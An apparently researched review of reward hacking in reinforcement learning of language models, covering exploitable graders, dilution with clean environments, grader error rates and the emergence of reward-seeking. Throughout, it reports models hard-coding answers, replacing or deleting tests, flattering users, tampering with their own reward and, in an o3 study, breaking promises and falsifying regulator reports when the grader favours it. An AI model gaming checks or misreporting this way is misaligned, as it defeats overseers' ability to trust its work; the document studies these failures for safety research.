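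Deng and colleagues fitted the SimHack simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the onset for the larger model under eight combinations of problem order and training settings. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. The onset varies so much by chance that using five real runs of each combination to predict the median of five others gave an error of 23.5%. SimHack also ranked the eight combinations fairly accurately, with a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and actual order.

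One of the eight predictions was probably easy. Both methods had exactly zero error on the run with a lower learning rate, most likely because hacking never reached half of the rollouts and the researchers recorded the last update as the onset. Without this run, SimHack's average error is 12.9%. Accurate predictions also don't prove that the estimated effects between individual problems are right, since different sets of effects could produce similar overall curves.

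### Which problems are exploitable, and when

Deng and colleagues used the fitted numbers to rank problems by how strongly a rewarded hack on each one encourages hacking on others. In one of the three highest-ranked problems in the environment with visible tests, the model had to count the ways to colour a grid, but its program returned memorised answers for three grid sizes and zero for all others. Such obvious hard-coding was at first much rarer than faulty solutions that happened to pass the visible tests, but it eventually dominated.

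If problems differ in this way, the number of exploitable environments doesn't fully measure the danger. Suppose that 5 of the developer's 50 exploitable environments each contribute 10 units of encouragement to hack, and the other 45 contribute 1 unit each. Repairing those five would remove 50 of the 95 units, while repairing five of the others would remove only 5. In the growth condition, k would have to be a weighted sum instead of a count.

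Problem difficulty is one likely source of such differences. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, an accepted exploit on a hard problem received about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy problem. The model did not adopt some exploits on easy problems, even though they should have been rewarded more than nine times per update at the start. Fifty flawed graders on hard tasks could therefore do far more harm than fifty on easy ones.

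The order of the problems also affects how soon hacking dominates. Deng and colleagues designed several orders by hand, used SimHack to choose four that should delay hacking, and tested them in real training runs. Hacking came to dominate 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders, and the model solved 4.7% more problems honestly before that point.

All eight orders used the same problems, so neither the number nor the share of exploitable environments can explain the delay in hacking. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems then come later, and on those few correct answers compete with the hack. The result gives some support to saving carefully checked environments for the end, but how hard the problems are may matter as much as whether they can be exploited.

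Some runs with more rollouts per problem had an earlier onset, measured in updates. The number of problems per update stayed the same, so a run with 64 rollouts per problem made four times as many attempts per update as one with 16. The earlier onset therefore does not show that the model needed fewer attempts or that more of the effect transferred between problems.

SimHack has not yet tested dilution. Every problem had a loophole, so the exploitable share was always 100%. Some runs used selected subsets of the problems, but Deng and colleagues do not report how subset size affected the onset. The simulator could estimate the effect of dilution if hacks earned nothing on some of the simulated problems, and this would cost far less than new training runs. But the simulator would have to predict the effect of clean problems without having learned from any.

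### Training on exploitable and clean prompts together

Ward and colleagues mixed clean and exploitable prompts, using arithmetic puzzles from *Countdown-Code*. Making half of the prompts clean clearly helped the model keep its ability to solve the puzzles without hacking. When all prompts were exploitable and the researchers did nothing to prevent hacking, two of three runs collapsed, and the models became much worse at solving the puzzles than before training. When half were clean, ordinary training gave about the same honest performance as the methods designed to prevent hacking.

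But the clean prompts included a statement that changes to the test would not count, so the model could behave differently on clean and exploitable puzzles, which lowers t. A developer who looked only at performance on clean puzzles could miss hacking on the exploitable ones.

The six small tasks for the 135-million-parameter model also had equal numbers of exploitable and clean prompts, but the differences between the two kinds were less obvious. For example, questions about cities were exploitable only if the city was in the Americas, and addition problems only if the sum exceeded 1,000. In a further experiment, Ward and colleagues penalised the hacks that their monitor could detect and varied the proportion of clean prompts. Hacking persisted in five of the six tasks even when half of the training samples came from clean prompts.

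This is weaker evidence for low transfer than it seems. In four of the six tasks, the hack was to add words such as "indeed" or "lovely" to the answer. On a clean prompt, these words earned no bonus but did not make the answer wrong, so little discouraged the hack from spreading to clean prompts, whatever the value of t.

The sorting task is more informative because copying the list replaces the honest answer. Copying prevailed over honest sorting even in the version where t was close to 1.

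About half or more of each mixture was exploitable, whereas only 5% or 0.5% of the environments in the developer's sets are. Even with high transfer, a hack that persists when half of the prompts are clean might disappear when 99.5% are.

### Adding tasks of a different kind

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) come closer to testing dilution in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on exploitable coding environments for 50 updates of 40 tasks each. They measured hacking on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. The hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on the part based on short programming problems, but only slightly on the part based on bugs in real software projects.

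The researchers also trained versions of the model that had first learned a set of written rules, including one against gaming evaluations. In some runs, they added 125 questions about these rules to every update and rewarded answers that followed them. This kept the number of visits to exploitable environments at 2,000 but lowered their share of all task visits from 100% to 24%. The models trained with the added questions did not hack less on ImpossibleBench than those trained on the coding tasks alone.

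Reinforcement learning experiments generally don't separate the number of exploitable tasks from their share of the training set, but this one partly does. The result supports the rule that the number matters rather than the share, but only for clean tasks that are very unlike the exploitable ones. The added questions needed a single written answer, so the model had no tests to tamper with and never saw the coding hacks fail. The questions were also much shorter than the coding tasks and made up only about a quarter of the sampled tokens. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that more of this training, or training in environments where the model also uses tools, might work better.

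Some of the added questions were about not gaming a metric, but rewarding the right answer in conversation did not stop the models from gaming tests in code. For this kind of clean task, t appears close to zero.

### Similar formats and different subjects

Ward and colleagues tested how far a hack learned on number puzzles spreads to ordinary programming. They gave problems from HumanEval and LeetCode to Qwen3-8B models trained on fully exploitable puzzles. The prompts had almost the same layout as the puzzles, with one file for the solution and another for the tests. The table shows totals across the kinds of hack they recorded.

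| Model | Hacking on HumanEval | Hacking on LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning on the puzzles | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| After reinforcement learning on the puzzles | 29.2% | 62.9% |

On HumanEval, most hacks replaced the tests with ones that always passed, as in the puzzles. On LeetCode, the most common hack was to hard-code the answers to the visible tests. This wasn't possible in the puzzles, so the models had learned more than one fixed trick.

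How far the exploit spread depended strongly on the prompt's layout. Ward and colleagues wrote five more versions of the prompts that looked less like the puzzles, and tested them on models trained with their own method, before the step that removes hacking. In four versions, the hacking rate stayed within about two percentage points of the original. In the fifth, which showed the tests but did not let the model edit them, the models still hard-coded 40.6% of the LeetCode answers, up from 12.3% before training.

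A change of subject therefore mattered less than a change of format in most of these tests. The models in the second comparison had hacked less during training, which may explain part of the difference. But if discouragement spreads in the same way, clean programming tasks could counteract a hack learned on number puzzles that use the same files and instructions.

A clean environment may discourage the exploit much more if it has the same format as the exploitable ones. Suppose that t is 0.1 for the original 950 clean environments and 0.005 for 9,000 new ones from another supplier. With the success rates used earlier, the original environments contribute 47.5 units of discouragement and the new ones only 22.5, although there are more than nine times as many new ones. These values of t are invented, but they show why buying many tasks in other formats could do little to discourage the exploit.

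### Beyond similar coding tasks

Transfer also appeared limited when GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 learned to hack by reinforcement learning alone. The trained models hacked more often on new coding tasks, and sometimes found hacks that the researchers had not expected. The researchers designed one new environment to tempt a model to take more processors than it was allowed, but the model mostly cheated by doing long calculations before the timer started.

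The models hacked much less on tasks outside software engineering. They often tried the first exploit they thought of and then gave up. In a maze task, they could have found and exploited the file that calculated the reward, but they usually did not look for it. The researchers concluded that the models had learned particular tricks and only a slight general preference for cheating, but cautioned that longer or more varied training might have produced a stronger preference. These results suggest that t is low between coding environments and unrelated tasks.

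*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found more transfer between dissimilar tasks. Training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming coding tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%.

In the same work, a version of the countermeasure trained on sycophancy lowered the gaming of code from 61.3% to 48.2%, while a version trained on all three behaviours studied lowered it to 21.4%. Training against sycophancy therefore seems to reduce the gaming of code, but much less than training that includes gaming itself. However, the countermeasure relies on an auditor that detects hacking, so the spread may reflect what the auditor learned to recognise rather than what the model learned to avoid.

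A model can also become better at finding loopholes in general. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models learned to exploit gaps in written regulations. The best checkpoint trained on historical regulations found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes in invented regulations than models trained directly on the invented ones. Choosing the best of several checkpoints somewhat overstates how well the skill transferred.

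A model that can recognise faulty graders could start hacking in new exploitable environments without clean environments becoming any more useful for discouraging the hack, because it has no need to try the hack on a sound grader.

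## Flaws that grow with the training set

New environments can be exploitable too, so adding 9,000 of them to the original set, which has 50 exploitable ones, may not lower the exploitable share. If a fraction r of the new environments is exploitable, the enlarged set contains 50 + 9,000r exploitable environments. The count rises whenever r is above zero, but the share falls only if r is below the original 5%.

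The table applies the growth condition to several values of r, with the same success rates as before (20% for honest attempts in exploitable environments and 50% in clean ones). It assumes that one hack works in every exploitable environment. The last column gives the level of transfer (t) above which the hack declines.

| Exploitable share of new environments | Count in the enlarged set | Share of the enlarged set | Transfer needed |
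|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 140 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 500 | 5% | 8.4% |
| 20% | 1,850 | 18.5% | 36% |

The original 1,000 environments also needed 8.4%, so buying 9,000 more does not make the hack any easier for the developer to suppress if the new environments are as flawed as the old ones, and makes it harder if they are worse.

### How many environments are exploitable

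In June 2026, the first version of *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* reported that 28.5% of the tasks it tested from SWE-bench Verified and 25.0% of those from R2E-Gym accepted a wrong solution. In both sets, the model has to fix or extend real software projects. The current version reports 22.4% for SWE-bench Verified and between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks for R2E-Gym.

In the audit, an attacker model, Claude Sonnet 4, received the bug report, the tests that a fix had to pass, and the beginning of the reference fix. It proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Patches passed on 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, but on three of these the attacker had returned the correct fix. On the other 11, at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference when both ran on the same inputs.

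The 49 tasks are a small, unrepresentative sample, taken from the start of the dataset and covering only two of its 12 software projects. Even a random sample of that size would only narrow the estimate to about 13% to 36%. For R2E-Gym, the audit sampled 20 tasks and got a usable result for 16. Four of those 16 accepted an attack, but on two of the four, the attacker's own description of its patches matched the correct fix.

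The rate also depends on the attacking model. With the same prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found wrong patches that passed on 57.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, averaged over three runs. The exploitable share of a training set can therefore rise as models improve, even if nobody adds an environment. However, these attackers had more help than a model in training, which normally has access to neither the hidden tests nor the reference fix. Without the excerpt from the reference fix, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%.

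The same audit examined solutions that had passed their tests and entered the training data of an open coding agent. It ran 873 that differed from the reference fix, and language models reviewing them judged 6.9% to be wrong. For R2E-Gym's training data, the figure was 5.4%. These solutions came from agents trying to do the task, unlike most of the attacks on benchmark tasks, which were deliberate attempts to cheat. Some still contained clear hacks, such as a patch that recognised the test's random seeds and looked up the answers in a table.

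### Tests that reject correct work

A much larger audit found that many graders also make the opposite error and reject correct fixes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, examined 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set for coding agents. Two families of language models judged each condition in the tests. When a model flagged a condition as possibly too strict, it had to write a reasonable alternative fix and show that the tests rejected it. By this standard, the tests rejected some correct fixes in 55% of the 2,001 tasks with completed judgments.

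Wrong fixes that passed were common too. In a set of 512 tasks that had survived the audit, 26.1% of the distinct passing patches were wrong, and 224 of the 432 tasks with any passing patch had at least one that was wrong. The researchers counted a patch as wrong only if both model families rejected it and a test run exposed a fault in existing behaviour. They could not determine whether a further 37.3% were correct, so the true proportion may be higher.

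Even if a test that rejects correct fixes doesn't reward any hack, it can make dilution less effective, because clean tasks that the model never solves do not discourage hacks. A model with 9 billion parameters failed all eight attempts at 54% of the tasks in the SWE-Gym pool from which Zhang and colleagues drew their original training set. If the developer's 9,000 new environments were all clean but equally hard for the model, only about 4,100 would discourage the hack.

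Many of those failures may be poor evidence of the model's ability. In a training set drawn from this pool, 74% of the tasks that the model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Removing every unsolved task would still leave the faulty tests in the tasks it sometimes solved, and these would continue to affect training.

Newly generated environments can have even more basic problems. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of tasks in unverified web environments written by language models could be completed within a step limit. In a random sample of 20 environments, *ProbeAgent* (2026) found one with a wrong expected answer and five more with an ambiguous output format. Such defects waste training or penalise good work, but they don't necessarily make an environment exploitable, so an overall defect rate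 is a poor estimate of r.

### When production outpaces repair

Developers can keep the share of exploitable environments down by checking new ones, but only if checking keeps pace with production. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case, and reward hacks and configuration errors began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them.

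In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. During that time, it flagged over 10% of the environments in its training mix and reinstated them only after repair. That figure includes broken tasks and configuration errors, so the exploitable share was smaller than the flagged share unless the review missed many exploits. The review did miss some flaws, and human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

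To test the effects of such flaws, the company then trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew were hackable. In simulations, the model attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Because all 80 environments were exploitable, the experiment does not show what effect they would have had if mixed with thousands of clean ones. In a follow-up statement, Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

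Repairing environments by hand takes a lot of work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of 731 coding tasks. According to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, this took 404 engineer-hours, or about 33 minutes for each task in the original set. At that rate, 9,000 environments would take almost 5,000 hours. The audit still found 23 hackable tasks in a sample of 100 from the repaired set.

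Automated repair is cheaper but can replace one flaw with another. In the audit, a language model wrote new tests to block known exploits, but the reference fix failed 61.9% of them. A developer who added those tests without checking them would close some loopholes with tests that also fail legitimate solutions.

### Random grading errors

The share of errors is the right measure when a grader makes mistakes at random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a grader that accepts correct attempts with one fixed probability and wrong attempts with another. These are the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR), and their difference is

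J = TPR − FPR.

A perfect grader has J = 1. A grader that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones has J = 0.8, whether the training set contains a hundred tasks or a million. As with the power law relating poisoned text to general quality, the number of errors doesn't matter by itself.

To see what J does in training, let p be the probability that the model's attempt at a task is wrong. A correct attempt earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so correct attempts earn J more. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, which makes the average difference in advantage J/σ. This changes the model's underlying tendency to give a wrong answer by an amount proportional to

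−p(1 − p) × J/σ.

The factor p(1 − p) appears because training needs both correct and wrong attempts to compare. Converting the tendency back into a probability adds the same factor again, so

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive as long as the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer. If J is zero, training has no consistent direction, and if J is negative, wrong answers become more common. Random errors with a positive J therefore change the rate of learning but not its eventual outcome, which is the meaning of the paper's title.

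Rad and colleagues tested this on about 10,000 Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B. They ran each solution against tests and then randomly reversed some of the verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of separate validation problems before training. The table gives its average accuracy after two passes through the training problems, over five runs per setting.

| J | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Accuracy after training |
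|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change in direction at J = 0 fits the theory well. The claim about the eventual outcome has less support, because the noisy runs had not caught up with the clean one when training stopped after 1,410 updates. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and in the theory that penalty makes final accuracy depend on J too.

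The two runs at J = 0.3 differ because σ depends on the kind of error. If the starting accuracy of 12.8% applied to every problem, σ would be about 0.19 when the grader only rejects correct solutions and 0.44 when it only accepts wrong ones. The formula then predicts that learning starts about 2.3 times as fast in the first case. The measured improvement was 3.2 percentage points in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

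### Why an average hides the bad environments

Suppose that 1% of environments accept every attempt and the other 99% grade perfectly. In each bad environment, J is zero because correct and wrong attempts are both accepted, so honest work has no advantage over a hack. But if wrong attempts are equally common in both groups, the average false-positive rate is 1% and the overall J is 0.99, which the random-error theory treats as almost perfect grading.

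The average can hide worse cases. If the bad environments accept every hack but reject half of the correct solutions, and all wrong attempts are hacks, J is −0.5 in those environments, but the average over the whole set is still 0.985.

Rad and colleagues' equation describes one prompt at a time, so it does not justify averaging J over different environments. An average makes sense only if the model behaves the same way in all of them, which corresponds to complete transfer in the growth condition. If the model can distinguish the flawed 1% of environments from the rest, training on the other 99% does not correct its behaviour in the flawed ones.

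J can also hide a hack within a single environment, because it treats all wrong attempts as one group. Suppose a grader accepts every correct solution and rejects every wrong one except those that delete the tests. If 1 in 1,000 wrong attempts deletes the tests before training, an audit at that point would measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a J of 0.999. If training then makes the hack more common, the false-positive rate rises towards 100% and J falls towards zero.

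### Errors that a model can learn to repeat

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that a model can trigger. They trained models with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters on sums of decimal numbers. Randomly accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones mostly delayed learning, as the theory predicts. In other runs, the grader accepted any answer that contained a particular word.

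When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly correct working, and their accuracy stopped improving early. When it was "python", they began writing code with invented outputs, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, cites final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct grader.

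The initial error rate did not predict which run would do worst. In another test, the grader accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one. When Egashira and colleagues changed it to accept only answers on one side of the correct one, it made fewer errors at the start but did more damage. They suggest that errors on both sides leave the model near the right answer, while errors on one side push it steadily away.

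Egashira and colleagues also diluted faulty grading with correct grading. When the errors had only stopped the model from learning, using a correct grader for one update in ten restored most of the lost progress. With the "python" error, this only slowed the collapse, and the correct grader had to score every second update to prevent it.

Even then, the models usually kept producing the rewarded pattern, and they learned to combine it with correct working, which earned reward from both graders. Correct grading kept the models accurate but did not remove the pattern, much as honest tasks did little to discourage "silver" in Prime Intellect's texts. Faulty updates still made up 50% to 90% of the mixtures, so these results do not show what happens at 0.5%.

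### Weak tests that training did not exploit

A grader can make the same error every time without giving the model a way to exploit it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks from the public MBPP set. The reward came from MBPP's original tests, about three per task, in one group of runs and from about a hundred additional tests per task in the other. Both groups used the same tasks, random seeds and number of updates.

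The original tests had flaws that nobody had planted. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task and identified 77 tasks where some solutions passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. During training, such solutions made up 45.9% of the rewarded attempts on those tasks and 2.1% on the others. On closer inspection, about half of them were actually wrong. Most of the rest failed because of problems with the additional tests or their time limits.

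Despite these errors, the model trained on the original tests did almost as well on new tasks. After 400 updates, its accuracy was 0.20 percentage points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. The proportion of rewarded solutions that failed the additional tests did not grow. The proportion also did not grow over 800 updates in a second experiment with two other small models, although for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise.

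The likely reason is that each wrong program worked on only one task. A faulty function for sorting dates might pass three weak tests, but the same mistake would earn no reward on a task about prime numbers. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong solutions were different programs. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of error, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching a general way to cheat.

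A few tasks accounted for most of the errors, so neither the number nor the share of these flaws is a good measure of the damage. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the rewarded failures. The samples taken before training predicted fairly well which tasks would produce the most errors (rank correlation 0.80), so a developer could find them without an expensive training run.

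The models were small and the tasks short, so stronger models might find more general exploits. But Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they trained their 9-billion-parameter coding agent. Adding tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong solutions did not detectably change performance on new tasks. Replacing tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes improved performance by 2.4 to 2.7 percentage points. Neither experiment measured whether the models became more likely to hack.

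If an audit finds 500 exploitable environments among 10,000, they may therefore be 500 isolated weak tests or 500 copies of one faulty grader. The second case, assumed in the table of transfer rates, could easily arise if a supplier builds thousands of tasks from one template. Each delivery would then add more environments that reward the same hack.

A feature shared by flawed tasks can also affect a model's behavior on other tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, including on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company traced the behavior to environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer, and changed those environments before resuming from an earlier checkpoint.

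## Whether more varied environments dilute reward-seeking

A model may learn a single exploit, such as rewriting the test file whenever it can. It may instead learn a broader habit that Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. That could mean rewriting the test on one task and writing a careful solution on the next.

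A model can learn a particular exploit without learning to seek reward, and vice versa. It may skip difficult tests without reasoning about reward, and a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour. Reward-seeking becomes visible only when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. In one test, a user asked a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

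More varied training is the standard remedy for many unwanted lessons. One reinforcement learning agent always found its coin at the right-hand end of the level, so it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Training it on levels with the coin elsewhere would correct this, because running right would earn less reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) argues that the same remedy may fail against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward can score as well as one that is trying to do the task, so training does not favor the second.

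### What clean environments do to the habit

A clean environment gives no reward for deleting the tests, but it may well reward a model for thinking about what the tests cover, since that could lead to an honest solution that handles more edge cases. This habit can spread even if the reward does not target it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* calls changes in untargeted traits "trait hitchhiking"; they occur as training makes some completions more likely and others less likely.

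A small change to the growth condition shows how much depends on the habit's effect in clean environments. This is again an illustration made for this text. Suppose that reward-seeking attempts always find the exploit in the developer's 50 exploitable environments and earn 1, while other attempts earn 0.2 on average. Let C be the number of clean environments, and g the average reward of reward-seeking attempts in them minus that of other attempts. If every effect transfers fully and the habit is still rare, the push on it over one pass is proportional to

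50 × 0.8 + C × g.

If honest attempts succeed half the time, a particular exploit that earns nothing in clean environments has g = −0.5, but g for the habit could be close to zero.

| Behaviour | Push with 950 clean environments | Push with 9,950 clean environments |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit that fails in clean environments | −435 | −4,935 |
| Habit that raises clean rewards by 0.01 | +49.5 | +139.5 |
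| Habit that makes no difference there | +40 | +40 |
| Habit that lowers clean rewards by 0.01 | +30.5 | −59.5 |

With full transfer, both sets easily suppress the exploit. The enlarged set suppresses the habit only if the habit lowers the average reward in clean environments by more than about 0.004. If the habit raises that reward even slightly, the added environments strengthen it. If it doesn't change the reward, only the exploitable environments affect the habit, as the count rule predicts.

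The habit could also make clean environments less useful against the exploit itself, because a model that recognises sound graders can avoid trying the exploit on them. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic that Claude Fable 5 represents more and less hackable environments differently, and that the difference grows during training.

### A model of competing skills

The 2026 post *Physics of RL* offers a mathematical model of how reward-seeking might emerge. It divides rollouts into those in which the model reasons about obtaining reward and those in which it does not. In each environment, the expected reward is

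p·s + (1 − p)·l,

where p is the probability of a reward-seeking rollout, s is the average reward of such rollouts (the reward-seeking skill), and l is the average reward of the others (the local skill). A local skill might be knowing how to fix date errors in one particular project. The model can eventually reach a perfect score either way.

If training follows the gradient of this reward, it changes the tendency towards reward-seeking by an amount proportional to

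p(1 − p)(s − l).

Reward-seeking therefore becomes more common while s is greater than l. But reward-seeking and the local skill both improve with practice, and each is practiced only in the rollouts that use it. If reward-seeking appears in 1% of rollouts, it gets 1% of the practice, so the local skill may catch up before reward-seeking has spread, even if reward-seeking earns more at first.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over a local skill in two ways. It can start with a large enough advantage over a skill that improves slowly, or it can start level with the skill and improve faster with practice.

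Adding environments changes the race because learning transfers between them. When a rollout in one environment reinforces reasoning about the grader, the model also does more of it in others. Suppose there are N similar environments and each passes on a fraction c of its effect to every other. In each environment, the push on the habit is then

1 + c(N − 1)

times as strong as it would be alone. If local skills do not transfer, they improve at the same speed as before. With enough environments, the habit takes over before the local skills catch up. Most of the practice then goes to the reward-seeking skill, which makes the result hard to reverse.

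*Physics of RL* defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. This number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

### Calculating a critical diversity

A simplified case with invented numbers shows why the line is straight. Suppose that reward-seeking rollouts initially earn 0.6 on average and the others 0.3, the habit and the skills respond equally fast to the same push, and only the habit transfers. While the habit is rare, its probability p grows at a rate proportional to p². One factor of p comes from the push above, and the other comes from converting the tendency back into a probability, as in the equation for random grading errors.

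Growth in proportion to p² means that 1/p falls at a rate that depends only on the remaining advantage and the amount of transfer. By the time the local skill has caught up, 1/p will have fallen by about 0.82 × (1 + c(N − 1)). The factor 0.82 comes from adding up the shrinking gap between 0.6 and the local skill as it rises from 0.3. If p₀ is the initial probability, the habit takes over when

0.82 × (1 + c(N − 1)) > 1/p₀.

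The table uses c = 0.1.

| Reward-seeking rollouts at the start | Critical diversity |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 1,200 environments |
| 0.2% | About 6,100 |
| 0.1% | About 12,200 |

A habit that is initially ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments to take over, which is why the line is straight. At an initial rate of 1%, the habit would not take over in the developer's original 1,000 environments but would in the enlarged set of 10,000, even though all the added environments are clean. This assumes that reward-seeking has the same advantage in the added environments as in the original ones.

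Some real environments are more alike than others, so *Physics of RL* also reports simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differ in their starting rates and skills. Each environment is a point in an abstract space, and learning transfers better between nearby points. With three different layouts of the points, critical diversity again rose as the habit became rarer. The post adjusts the scale of each layout to keep the numbers manageable, so the simulations do not predict how many real environments would be needed.

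### Assumptions and objections

The result depends on two assumptions, that reward-seeking earns more reward than the alternatives on average and that it transfers between environments at least as well as direct skills do. The first assumption is plausible when many graders are exploitable, because a model that looks for flaws will find some. It is less obvious in clean environments, where the model could spend that effort on the task instead. A penalty for long reasoning would further reduce the advantage of reward-seeking.

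The second assumption may fail if honest skills also transfer widely. In the replies to *Physics of RL*, one commenter points out that arithmetic probably generalises well too and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. More varied tasks could therefore favour better planning, debugging or arithmetic rather than reward-seeking. If those skills transferred as well as reward-seeking does, extra environments would speed up the learning of both.

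Another commenter wants the model to include how hard a skill is to learn. If reward-seeking replaces many separate local skills, it is an easier way to reach the same performance, and training might favour it however rare it was at first. But if a reward-seeker still needs the local skill in every environment, reward-seeking is one more thing to learn and brings little benefit. For example, an AI that knows the grader runs a test suite still has to learn how to fix a memory leak.

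A third reply is that reward-seeking may not improve faster with practice than a drive specific to one context. Thinking about reward might lead a model to try more effective strategies, but a context-specific drive might bring the best strategies to mind more readily.

The model assumes the two skills are separate, so practice at solving a task honestly does not help a reward-seeker solve it. This is unrealistic, but according to the post, allowing such help would make reward-seeking more likely to win. The model also adds up transfer from all environments without limit. If the hundredth coding environment teaches little that the first 99 did not, total transfer would grow more slowly than the number of environments, and the critical diversity would be higher.

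### More variety at fixed compute

*Physics of RL* models training that continues until nothing changes, so it does not describe runs that end early. But its reasoning suggests that more varied environments could also favour reward-seeking in a run of fixed length.

If a developer goes from 1,000 to 10,000 environments without lengthening the run, each environment gets a tenth as many visits, so a skill that works in only one environment gets a tenth of the practice. A habit that transfers between environments is still reinforced by almost every visit. With c at 0.1, the total reinforcement of the habit in each environment hardly changes, because ten times as many environments each contribute a tenth as much.

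Dilution worked better against a particular exploit when the length of the run was fixed, because it cut the number of exposures from 200 to 20. But shortening the practice in each environment could strengthen the habit of reward-seeking by removing its main competitor.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that could help test this argument. The framework quantitatively describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers report verifying it across different reinforcement learning pipelines and models. These tests support its account of how traits spread, but the effect of variety would also depend on how well reward-seeking transfers and how much it helps, which could differ between training runs.

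### Reward-seeking during the training of o3

The most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking comes from Højmark and colleagues. They studied four checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and company memos, that presented the grader's preferences as fact. They did this instead of telling the model those preferences directly, because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise a test.

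A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style might adopt it because it assumes that users like it too. To rule this out, the researchers gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader favours list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) while users favour ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is

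rate of comprehensions when the grader favours them − rate when the grader favours loops.

If the two copies used comprehensions in 70% and 40% of their programs, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users instead would have a negative gap.

The researchers repeated this with 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but smaller and less certain on the other two.

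Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
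| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. In a second evaluation, where the model could falsify figures in a report to regulators, the early checkpoint's behavior also differed little between the two beliefs, while the late checkpoint's differed a lot.

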